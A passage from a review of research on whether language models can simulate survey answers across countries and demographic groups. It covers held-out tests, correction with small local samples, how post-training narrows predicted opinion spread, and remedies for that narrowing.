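Cao and colleagues then replaced the country in each prompt with a randomly chosen one, but still compared the prediction with the original country's answers. For example, a question about Kenya might name Japan. The fine-tuned model still scored 0.826, keeping 0.176 of its total gain of 0.231. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from a pattern of answers that countries share, and the rest came from knowledge tied to the country.

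The other models give a similar picture:

| Model | Before tuning, right country | After tuning, random country | After tuning, right country | Share of gain without the right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.859 | 71% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.756 | 0.820 | 0.869 | 57% |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.858 | 61% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 76% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.764 | 0.781 | 88% |
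| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.816 | 68% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.683 | 0.789 | 0.821 | 77% |

The percentages depend heavily on a model's initial score. Llama3-8B-Instruct gained more from the right name than any other model (0.055), but this is a small share of its total gain because its initial score was so low.

The split is also only approximate. A wrong name can pull the prediction towards the wrong country, so a model that predicted only the shared pattern might score above 0.826. The right name also helped a little before fine-tuning, when Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.626 with a random country and 0.650 with the right one. Fine-tuning increased the benefit of the right name from 0.024 to 0.055, which accounts for only 13% of the total gain. But improvements may be harder to get close to a perfect score, and after fine-tuning the right name closed about a third of the gap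 between 0.826 and a perfect score.

Fine-tuning made every model more sensitive to the country. For the other six models, giving the correct country name improved results by 0.012 or less before fine-tuning and by 0.017 to 0.049 afterwards. The fine-tuning data contained no African answers, so the models must have inferred those answers from other countries or made better use of what they had learned earlier. Some of that earlier knowledge may have come from this survey, whose results were public before several of the models were released, so a country left out of fine-tuning isn't necessarily new to the model.

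Two other results complicate the comparison. Shuffling the answer options lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.881 to 0.820, a slightly larger drop than naming a random country caused, so part of what it had learned depended on the order of the options. Cao and colleagues' baseline, which predicts the average answers of the training countries, scored only 0.509. This is hard to reconcile with the random-country control, because a model that had learned only the shared pattern would predict roughly that average. The baseline may contain an error. A reliable version would measure the shared pattern more directly than naming a random country does.

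### New questions are harder than new countries

Llama3-8B-Instruct did worse on unfamiliar questions than in unfamiliar countries:

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning, random country | After tuning, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
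| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

On new questions, the model predicted answers from the African countries as accurately as those from the 46 countries it had trained on. Training on a country's answers to 150 other questions apparently didn't help it predict that country's answers on politics. The right country's name also made less difference on these questions, adding 0.020 to 0.032.

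The gain that remains with a new question and a random country can't come from learning the usual answers to that question, because the model never saw any. The model may have learned something more general, such as how widely survey answers tend to spread across the options. The Vicuna and Llama models all did worse on new questions, but the three Qwen models did not, so the pattern may depend on the model.

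The fine-tuned models also did better on a separate survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Llama3-8B-Instruct's similarity rose from 0.613 to 0.755 in the medium-GDP countries, and it identified the most common answer 57% of the time, up from 45%. Cao and colleagues report no random-country control for that survey, so the improvement could come largely from the shared pattern. They also found that both with and without fine-tuning, the models' predictions differed less between countries than people's answers did.

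### New surveys and groups in the United States

Training on more questions might help models predict answers to new ones. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, 2025) trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Their dataset, SubPOP, gives the answers of 22 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as region, education and politics. They tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other rounds of the panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which another institute runs.

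The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers for the smallest and largest of the researchers' four models. The rows without fine-tuning use the best prompt they tried.

| Prediction | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
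| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Sampling error in the survey | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B was barely more accurate than assigning every option the same share. Afterwards, both models did nearly as well on the other institute's survey as on Pew's, so they hadn't just learned Pew's style of question. But even the best predictions missed the real answers by about three times as much as sampling error alone would produce.

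More data of the same kind would close this gap slowly. Training on a quarter of the questions produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to lower its distance on the Pew questions from 0.096 to 0.07.

Suh and colleagues also ran a test similar to the random-country control, in which they named one group and compared the prediction with another group's answers. People's real answers differ more when their levels of education are further apart. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reproduced this pattern across six levels of education after training on only two of them, but the untuned model did not. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned to use the group's name. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that, and interpolating between levels of education within one country is probably easier than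 predicting a country with no close equivalent in the data.

### Predicting one answer from others

A person's answers to other questions could also replace local training data. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. Three language models, without fine-tuning, predicted each respondent's answers to 14 questions from their demographic details and their answers to 28 others. The prompt also stated how the population as a whole had answered, so the models had some local information.

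The best language model, Qwen3.5, predicted 52.1% of answers exactly, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest trained on about 960 other local respondents reached 58.3%, so Qwen3.5's improvement over the 46.6% baseline was a little under half of the random forest's.

The difference was much larger for some questions. The language models averaged 67% and the forest 66% on the question of which party would best improve welfare. But the language models averaged 23% and the forest 56% on placing people on an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China. Ku and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to the difficulty of the scale, but the forest predicted answers on the same scale. The language models may have lacked a pattern specific to Taiwan that the forest could learn from other respondents. Their prompt did include answers to related questions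 about identity and the pace of unification.

### Leaving out countries, values or scenario texts

A held-out test is more informative when researchers can compare the effects of leaving out different things. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *CC-MEDIATION*, using 1,661 artificial conversations in which characters from two countries disagree about a value, such as whether heavy drinkers make acceptable neighbours. A model had to decide at which turn a mediator should step in and then write what the mediator would say.

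The researchers fine-tuned three models and tested them under normal conditions, then retrained them three times: once without any scenario with China, Canada or Japan, once without any scenario about tolerance of neighbours, and once without the five most common scenario texts. In the table, timing is the percentage of conversations in which the model chose the right turn. Another language model rated the mediator's words from 1 to 5.

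| Left out of training | Scenarios removed | Timing: Llama / Gemma / Phi | Rating: Llama / Gemma / Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | – | 98 / 97 / 92 | 4.2 / 4.3 / 2.9 |
| China, Canada and Japan | 905 | 84 / 79 / 39 | 2.0 / 2.1 / 1.6 |
| Tolerance of neighbours | 330 | 98 / 95 / 76 | 3.6 / 4.1 / 1.8 |
| Five commonest texts | 222 | 97 / 97 / 74 | 3.8 / 4.1 / 2.2 |

Llama and Gemma got much worse only when the countries were left out of training. Even then, their timing was far better than before fine-tuning, when they chose the right turn 33% and 22% of the time. But the ratings of what they wrote fell by half, to below the untuned models' ratings on the standard test (2.9 and 2.6). Phi, the smallest model, got worse in all three cases.

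Lee and colleagues conclude that the models depend on cultural context about particular countries and did not simply memorise the scenario texts. The claim about memorisation is well supported, but the claim about cultural context is less certain because leaving out three countries removed more than half of the scenarios. Only 756 remained for training, compared with 1,331 when neighbour tolerance was left out and 1,439 when the common texts were left out. Removing the same number of scenarios, 905, at random would show how much of the loss came from having less data.

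The rating also measured whether the mediator followed the right strategy for the speaker's attitude, such as stressing shared concerns when someone treated the other culture as a threat. It did not directly measure knowledge of China, Canada or Japan. GPT-4o-mini wrote the conversations, so the test concerns that model's portrayal of the countries, not real disputes.

### Correcting a model with a small local sample

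If a few people in the new place can answer the question, researchers can use their answers to correct the model's estimate. This is called rectification. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested it on American surveys. The method needs a small sample of people who have answered, and a larger group from the same population for whom researchers know only details such as age and sex. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The corrected estimate is

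estimate = ȳ + λ(M − m)

where ȳ is the average real answer in the small sample, m is the average prediction for the same people, M is the average prediction for the larger group, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight the model gets.

Suppose 100 people rate an act 3.2 on average, and the model predicts an average of 3.8 for them and 3.7 for the larger group. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3.2 + (3.7 − 3.8) = 3.1. If all the predictions are 0.6 too high, the error cancels out because it is in both averages. The −0.1 adjustment comes from the model's prediction that the 100 people are slightly more approving than the larger group, perhaps because they include too many young people.

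The variance of the estimate shows how useful the model is. With n people in the sample, N in the larger group, real answers y and predictions ŷ, it is

λ²Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − λŷ)/n

When N is very large, the first term is close to zero. The second term is smallest when λ = rσₜ/σₚ, where r is the correlation between real answers and predictions, and σₜ and σₚ are their respective standard deviations. This is the same factor that gave predictions the right spread in the discussion of calibration. The variance is then σₜ²(1 − r²)/n, so n answers with the model give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) answers without it. With a correlation of 0.35, 100 answers give the same precision as about 114 without the model. Matching the precision of 200 would require a correlation of 0.71.

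Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers to estimate people's average energy intake, standard of living compared with their parents', and rating of the Supreme Court's political neutrality. The errors below are percentages of the true average, and the last column shows how much the model increased the effective size of the human sample.

| Source of the predictions | Average error before | Average error after | Gain in effective sample |
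|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographic details | 55.60% | 4.34% | 3.97% |
| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 50.76% | 5.35% | 6.92% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 34.66% | 2.82% | 1.71% |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 86.23% | 3.45% | 1.34% |

The SubPOP model's large initial error came mostly from energy intake, which is very different from the opinion questions it was trained on. But its estimates for the two opinion questions were also off by 45% and 33%. A model that does well on new questions on average can still do badly on a particular one.

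Correction greatly reduced the errors, but mainly because the corrected estimates relied on the human answers. The weight on the model's predictions, λ, averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 on the three questions, so the estimates were close to the plain average of the 100 answers. With λ fixed at 1, they were less precise than that average. The number of people needed therefore depends mostly on the precision required. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.12, and halving that error takes 400 answers. The language model improves precision so little that it reduces the number of interviews needed by only a few.

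Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found the same with a South Korean survey about COVID-19 and a sample of 74 people. Respondents rated the accuracy of false claims at 2.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. One prompting method estimated 1.77 and another 2.02. Correction changed these estimates to 2.12 and 2.11, which improved the first but made the second worse. The corrected estimates are almost the same, presumably because both reflect who happened to be in the sample.

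Correction requires people whose answers are not in the model's training data. Choi and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised people's answers makes no errors on them, and so appears to need no correction. In their test, correcting a model with the same 74 people it was fine-tuned on moved its estimate only from 1.57 to 1.58. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between fine-tuning and correction, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

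A correction for the whole population can also make estimates worse for part of it. In the energy-intake data, it reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Women would need a correction based on enough answers from women.

### Why the correction needs local answers

Without answers from a country, researchers have no sample mean ȳ, so they can't measure how far the model's predictions are from what people there would say. Using a sample from another country breaks the requirement that both groups come from the same population. Suppose a model's ratings are 0.6 too low in the country with the sample and 0.3 too high in the new one. Correcting the new country's estimate by adding 0.6 would triple its error to 0.9.

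A correction borrowed from another country fixes only the errors that the model makes about both countries. If the model is too strict everywhere, as the four models in the study of 90 societies were on average, survey answers from other countries can reduce that strictness, but they can't show how much stricter or more lenient the model is about the new country than about the others. Fine-tuning on other countries has a similar limit, since most of what it added in the random-country control was common to many countries.

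## How training narrows the predicted range of opinion within a country

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate disagreement among people in the same country. They describe one person at a time to a model and treat its answers as a sample of the population. Both general post-training and further training on survey answers can make this sample more uniform than the real population.

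### From raw model to survey specialist

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested models on 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 12 countries. The six questions covered the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, homosexuality, and wife-beating. For each pair, the model received a description of the respondent in about 60 words and had to return one number. The description gave the person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and rough position on the two axes of the cultural map. Eleven models had no special training on the survey, and five were trained on respondents' answers to 15 other questions.

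Ziaei computed the spread ratio for each question in each country and averaged the results. The models always gave their most probable answer, so predictions within a country could differ only if the descriptions differed.

One series of models shows the effect of each training stage. It starts with Llama 3.1 70B before any post-training and continues through the three stages that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3. Ziaei then fine-tuned the second-stage model on the survey. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

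| Model | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Western countries | Other countries | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After learning from example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| After learning from preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| After rewards for checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
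| Preference stage plus survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The first stage of post-training halved the spread of predicted answers, raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, and opened a gap between Western and other countries. The later stages changed little. Survey training then raised accuracy by 8.2 points and narrowed the spread further. It still brought the predicted answers closer to the real ones overall, reducing the Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55, because better average answers outweighed the loss of spread.

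The raw model's ratio of 1.22 isn't a success either. Its average error on individual answers was larger than that of the other four models, so some of its extra spread was probably noise. Its prompt was also formatted differently, because it had not learned to hold a conversation, and this may explain part of the drop at the first stage.

### Why exact-match scoring rewards the commonest answer

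Accuracy here means the share of predictions that match the respondent's answer exactly. Suppose 60% of people say yes to a question and nothing in their descriptions indicates which ones. A model that always says yes is right 60% of the time. A model that says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time reproduces the population's split, but is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. With more options, the accuracy of a model that gives each answer in proportion to its share is the sum of the squared shares, which is never more than the largest share.

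Accuracy is weak evidence that a model captures the range of opinion within a country, because two simple baselines achieve comparable accuracy with a spread ratio of zero within each country. The first gives every respondent the most common answer to each question, regardless of country, and scores 52.6%. Of the eleven models without survey training, only GPT-4o beat that, by 0.2 points. The second gives everyone the most common answer in their own country and scores 63.2%, though Ziaei took those answers from the test data, which slightly raises the score. The survey-trained Tulu model scores 57.9%, halfway between the two baselines.

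The training method probably added to the narrowing. Ziaei used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected answer was a different one from someone else. In the yes-or-no example, yes would be preferred in 60% of pairs, or 1.5 times as often as no. According to the standard theory of the method, full training multiplies the model's starting odds by this ratio raised to a power, which was 20 in Ziaei's settings. If the model began with even odds, the odds of yes would become 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Ziaei's training made only one pass through the data, so the actual effect was smaller.

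Supervised training on individual answers does not inherently favor one answer, because its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real share of people giving each answer. In the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised survey training lowered the spread ratio from 0.73 to 0.68, and preference training lowered it to 0.62. Preference training was expected to lower it more, but the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

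### Accuracy hides the loss outside the West

The survey-trained Tulu model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread in Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria:

| Country | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Ratio if every prediction were the true average for the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Australia | 57.5% | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
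| Germany | 56.9% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The model was further from the real distribution of answers outside the West (a distance of 0.65) than in Western countries (0.40), even though it was right more often outside the West (59.5% of the time, against 55.8%).

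The last column is Ziaei's estimate of how much predictions would vary if a model gave the true average answer for each description. Predictions for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya vary less than this, and Ziaei concludes that the model discarded variation that the descriptions support. That is possible, but predictions can also vary less than the estimate if a model has learned everything the descriptions indicate and predicts the most common answer. If 90% of one group and 70% of another choose "never justifiable", such a model would predict that answer for both groups, even though their averages differ. Some of the gap between Nigeria and Britain may therefore come from how opinion is distributed in each country rather than from what the model has learned.

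The predicted range narrowed most on the question about wife-beating. The survey-trained model predicted "never justifiable", or 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, for all 1,544 respondents, and was right 79% of the time. In Kenya, the average answer was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. GPT-4o also gave the same answer for every respondent. Ziaei suggests that these models learned the socially desirable answer, but it is also the most common answer, so the results on this question can't show which one they learned. Qwen had the same kind of preference training but didn't collapse, with a ratio of 1.02 on this question.

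Ziaei's results come from six questions, all asked in English. Two also helped determine the respondents' positions on the cultural map, so the descriptions partly revealed the answers to them. Without those two, the Tulu model's ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The gap between Western and other countries appeared in every post-trained model except those in the Qwen family, where it was at most 0.08.

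### Does the narrowing begin at the first stage?

Post-training also narrows models' answers in other work, but the timing differs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gave models explicit targets, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage, this error was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training with rewards for checkable tasks. The error rose at every stage, whereas in the Tulu series almost all the narrowing came at the first.

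The two tests measure different abilities. Jang and colleagues sampled repeated answers to one prompt, while Ziaei compared single answers across descriptions. The models also differ, so the results don't show whether preference training generally adds to the problem. *The One-Word Census* (2026) supports Ziaei's finding on the first stage of post-training, learning from examples. When the related model OLMo 3.1 32B was asked to pick a word from a category, the entropy of its answers, a measure of their variety, fell from 5.88 bits before post-training to 2.44 bits after this stage. Part of that drop comes from the model learning to answer the question at all.

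Jang and colleagues also provide evidence that post-training causes the effect. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after instruction training and added varying amounts of it to the earlier weights. In Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. Further training that was not aimed at following instructions had no such effect, even over trillions of words.

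The narrowing is less harmful when people mostly agree. *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction-trained models predicted human answers better than raw models on questions with a clear consensus, but worse on divisive ones. Fine-tuning on survey data doesn't always narrow the range. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the average variance of the predicted answers was 0.06 without fine-tuning and 0.09 with it, close to the 0.10 among real respondents. The fine-tuned models' answers still differed significantly from the real distribution on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

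### Raising the sampling temperature

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to sample them instead of always taking the most probable one. Sampling at temperature T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature near 0 almost always gives the top answer, a temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and higher temperatures make them more equal.

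Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the survey-trained Tulu model's answers and moved its spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. This implies that the model gave its top answer an average probability of about 96%, although that answer was right only 58% of the time. Qwen's ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but its answers came no closer to the real distribution.

Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1, but Jang and colleagues' results suggest that temperatures would have to be extreme to widen the spread of answers much. In some of their tests, GPT-4o's top answer was over a million times as probable as the next. Turning such odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

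### Rewarding the distribution and mixing models

Ziaei next trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, a method that generates several answers to a prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Rewarding exact matches changed almost nothing. A second reward, meant to teach the distribution of answers, scored each answer by dividing the share of people in that country who gave it by the share who gave the most common answer. With this reward, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

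In the yes-or-no example, yes gets 1 point and no gets 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so always saying yes averages 1 point, while answering in the right proportions averages 0.87. Any reward that scores answers one at a time in this way favours the most common answer. To favour the right proportions, a reward would have to compare a batch of answers with the human distribution, much as Cao and colleagues' training compared predicted shares with real ones.

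Mixing two models worked slightly better. Ziaei took 95% of answers from the survey-trained Tulu model and 5% from Qwen without survey training. On data not used to choose these proportions, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Nigeria's spread ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

Some of the added spread may be noise. On the wife-beating question, replacing 5% of the identical predictions with random numbers from 1 to 10 would raise Nigeria's ratio from 0 to about 0.59. The small improvement in Wasserstein distance is better evidence that mixing helped.

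### Asking for the distribution directly

Models can often describe a range of answers that they don't produce when answering as individuals. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When it answered as 100 different people, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 22% when it estimated the percentages directly. When it answered the same question as the same person 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs.

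Ziaei's version of this remedy produced too much variation. GPT-4o estimated a distribution for each described person, and Ziaei drew one answer from it. The spread ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, and accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, since even perfect sampling is less accurate than always predicting the most common answer. But the spread ratio reached 2.02 for the importance of family, on which nearly everyone agrees. Jang and colleagues asked for one distribution for the whole population, whereas Ziaei's method adds the range predicted for each person to the differences between people. It therefore produces too much variation if the model gives each person a range close to that of the whole country.

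### Calibrating personas built from survey values

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, changed both the descriptions and the way they used the model's probabilities. They turned real respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map into short phrases and combined the phrases into personas. They then averaged the model's answer probabilities over many personas from the same country. They tested this on other World Values Survey questions in ten countries, nine of them at the edges of the map.

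These personas predicted country averages better than prompts that gave only a country or a person's demographic details. The largest gains were for countries that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana. But the predicted answers still varied too little, and raising the temperature to increase the variation pulls the average towards the middle of the scale.

Their correction raises the temperature and then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's value on the scale. They choose β so that the average returns to its original value. An invented five-point question shows the effect:

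| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 1% | 1% | 4% | 90% | 4% | 3.95 | 0.46 |
| Temperature of 2 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 61.3% | 12.9% | 3.68 | 1.00 |
| Average restored | 2.5% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 65.0% | 19.2% | 3.95 | 0.81 |

Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions. This correction brought the variances much closer to the human ones and, by design, left the country averages unchanged. It is the most successful of these remedies, but it needs survey answers from the country both to build the personas and to set the temperature. Abels and colleagues don't claim it predicts individuals accurately.

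### Flattening and caricature

Other studies report nearly the opposite error, in which models make groups look more different than they are. Overusing the most common answer can cause both errors. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another say yes. A model that gives everyone their country's most common answer turns a difference of 10 points into one of 100. If the real shares are 90% and 70%, the same model predicts no difference.

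Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found that the same four models exaggerated differences between countries with one kind of prompt and understated them with another. They measured how far each country's distribution of answers lay from the average of all the countries, for both simulated and real people. When the prompt gave only a country, the simulated differences were 184% to 501% as large as the real ones. With detailed personas, they were 14% to 59% as large.

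The detailed personas probably caused some of the flattening, because Chae and colleagues drew the personas' traits from the same list for every country. Yet these personas usually scored better on common measures of accuracy. On the World Values Survey questions, erasing all real differences between countries would produce an error only 9.3% as large as the models' typical error, so overall accuracy is a poor test of whether those differences survive. Chae and colleagues' own measure does not account for the direction of differences, so two countries could swap answers without changing the score.

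Chae and colleagues found exaggerated differences between countries when prompts named only the country, while Eriksson and colleagues, who also named only the society, found a narrow spread between societies for everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues asked for a population's average rating, whereas Chae and colleagues asked the model to answer as one person at a time. Repeated individual answers can concentrate on one option in each country and make the distributions differ more. The studies also used different models and questions, so the form of the request may not be the whole explanation.

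*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models exaggerate the differences between groups of people in both an American survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in models' answers. None of the four models predicted individuals' answers better than a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographic details.

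The share of variation that a trait explains rises when the gaps between groups widen, and also when the variation inside each group shrinks. For narrowing alone to raise the share from 1.5% to 67%, the variance inside the groups would have to fall to less than 1% of its real size. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues found that the gaps were two to four times too wide. With gaps four times too wide, the variance inside the groups would only have to fall to about 12% of its real size.

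*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), by contrast, reports that models often simulated very similar answers for human groups that differ substantially. The direction of the error evidently depends on the groups, questions and prompts.

### Matching simulated people to real ones

Two studies of the European Social Survey checked simulated answers against the person behind each description. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used 14,000 respondents from 28 countries and 15 questions about attitudes. Each description gave the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Suchecki and Florès then divided the variance of the answers into a part that the description could explain and a part that it couldn't, taking the total human variance as 1:

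| Source of answers | Explained by the description | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance is close to the human total, but differences between descriptions account for about three times as much variance as they do among real people, and the variation among people with similar descriptions is less than a third of its real size. A spread ratio based on the total would not show either error. Asking GPT-5-mini the same questions again didn't supply the missing variation, since the differences between runs amounted to only 12% of the unexplained human variance.

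The models seem to rely too heavily on details that resemble the question. Whether someone cares about nature accounted for 62% of the explained variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in real people's answers. Both models' answers varied more than human answers on whether children should learn obedience, but far less on interest in politics, where 80% to 89% of simulated people were "quite interested", compared with 33% of real people.

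Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small models on 42 questions in 30 countries. Adding the country's name to a description of someone's age and sex raised the typical correlation between predicted and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding more personal details did not consistently improve the predictions. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave a similar correlation, 0.55, and its estimates were much closer to the real averages.

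The answer format also mattered. When the prompt gave a scale only as numbers, the main model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions. On 10 of these, higher numbers meant less of what the question asked about. Labeling both ends of the scale in words removed most of the problem, so some errors that look like ignorance of cultural differences may come from misreading the scale.

The two studies differ on how much simulated answers reveal about individuals. Suchecki and Florès found correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with the matched person's answers. Wang found correlations of at most 0.028, although a simple statistical model using five demographic details reached 0.210. Wang measured correlations within each country, whereas Suchecki and Florès pooled countries, so their figures include differences between countries. Suchecki and Florès also included personal values in their descriptions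 and used newer models.

The findings also differ on the source of the variation. In Wang's repeated runs, 95% of a model's variation within a country was random, whereas the descriptions explained about 70% of the variation in the models Suchecki and Florès tested. A model's answers can therefore correlate poorly with those of real individuals because they are random or because the model applies a wrong rule too consistently.

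Correcting the spread of answers to each question would still not guarantee realistic simulated respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated respondents' complete sets of answers to 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They divided the distance from real respondents to the nearest simulated one by the distance to the nearest other real respondent, so a score of 1 is a match. On the World Values Survey, six models scored 1.20 to 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the real distribution for that question, which ignores how a person's answers fit together, scored 1.16, closer to a match than any of the models.

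Some models simulated respondents who were too close to the typical real respondent, while others, on the election survey, produced combinations of answers unlike anyone's in the sample. Changing the temperature barely affected the scores. After Kumagae and Kaneko forced the models' answers to match the real share for each answer on every question, the scores improved only to between 1.13 and 1.15. A purely statistical method that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions reached 1.04, though it had access to the real answers.

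## Predicting when two sets of norms conflict

Even for a model that captured the full range of opinion in every country, prediction would be harder when more than one standard applies to the same act. This can happen when people from two cultures meet, as in the artificial disputes that Lee and colleagues used to train mediators. A culture's rule can also conflict with a personal preference, for example when a hungry guest in India would rather start eating than wait for the host. Two rules of the same culture can conflict too, as when someone tidying a kitchen has to decide whether to deal first with a dirty plate on the table or broken glass on the floor.

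### One probability for two groups

Suppose an act is acceptable with probability 0.9 under the norms of group A and 0.2 under those of group B, and A's norms apply with probability 0.6. The pooled probability that the act is acceptable is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The prediction of 0.62 is correct on average over many such cases, but it is 0.28 too low for A and 0.42 too high for B. By the variance formula for pooled norms, half of the uncertainty about the judgment comes from not knowing which norms apply, and half from disagreement within each group. A single community in which 62% of people accept the act would produce the same prediction, but all of the uncertainty would come from disagreement within that community, and more information about the setting would not reduce it.

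A model can try to infer which norms apply. Suppose an invitation is in a style that B's members use three times as often as A's members do. The odds of A fall from 1.5 to 0.5, so the probability of A falls to one third and the predicted acceptance to 0.43. The estimate has moved in the right direction if the hosts belong to B, but it still fits neither group.

Asking can settle which norms apply. Suppose an acceptable act scores one point, an unacceptable act loses one, and doing nothing scores zero. Acting on the pooled estimate earns 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 points on average. Someone who asks first will act only under A's norms, where the act earns 0.8 points on average, for an overall average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Asking is therefore worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.24 points. If an unacceptable act loses three points, doing nothing is better than acting on the pooled estimate, and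 asking is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.36 points.

When nobody is available to ask, a model that gives advice can report that 90% of one group would accept the act but only 20% of the other would. This is more useful than a single figure of 62%, provided both figures are roughly right.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

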